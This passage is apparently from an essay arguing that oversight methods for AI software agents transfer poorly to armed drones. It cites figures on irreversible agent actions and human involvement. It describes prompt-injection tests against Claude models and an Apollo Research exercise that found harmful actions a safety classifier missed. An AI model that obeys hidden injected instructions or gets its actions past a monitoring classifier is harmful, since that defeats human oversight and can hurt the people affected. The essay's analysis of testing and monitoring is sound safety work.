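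The case for monitoring depends on people being able to undo mistakes, so it transfers much less well to armed drones. In the February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 of the nearly one million in the sample. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can test a change and restore an earlier version. A programmer who notices a bad edit after ten minutes has usually lost only ten minutes of work, whereas the pilot of a drone that has locked on from 500 metres has 18 seconds to intervene and cannot undo the strike.

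The study also found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the logs sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. If weapons follow the same pattern, people will be least involved in the missions that are hardest to predict.

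Ordinary users rarely try to defeat the safeguards on their own agents, but an enemy would. The closest civilian equivalent of an enemy attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 of these attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the testers had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined opponent would refine them against the model in use.

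In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, looked for harmful actions that the classifier would miss. It showed Anthropic some that had got through, and the engineers used them to strengthen the classifier, reducing the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Unlike Apollo, an enemy who found a way to make a drone mistake a hospital truck for a rocket launcher would have no reason to report it.

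In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can check its figures on oversight. Evaluators would need similar access to military logs, along with reports of errors from the people affected, which software companies mostly get without asking. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the file's owner eventually complains, but after a strike on the wrong target, the people who could report the mistake may be dead, and the log will show an approved recommendation and a hit.
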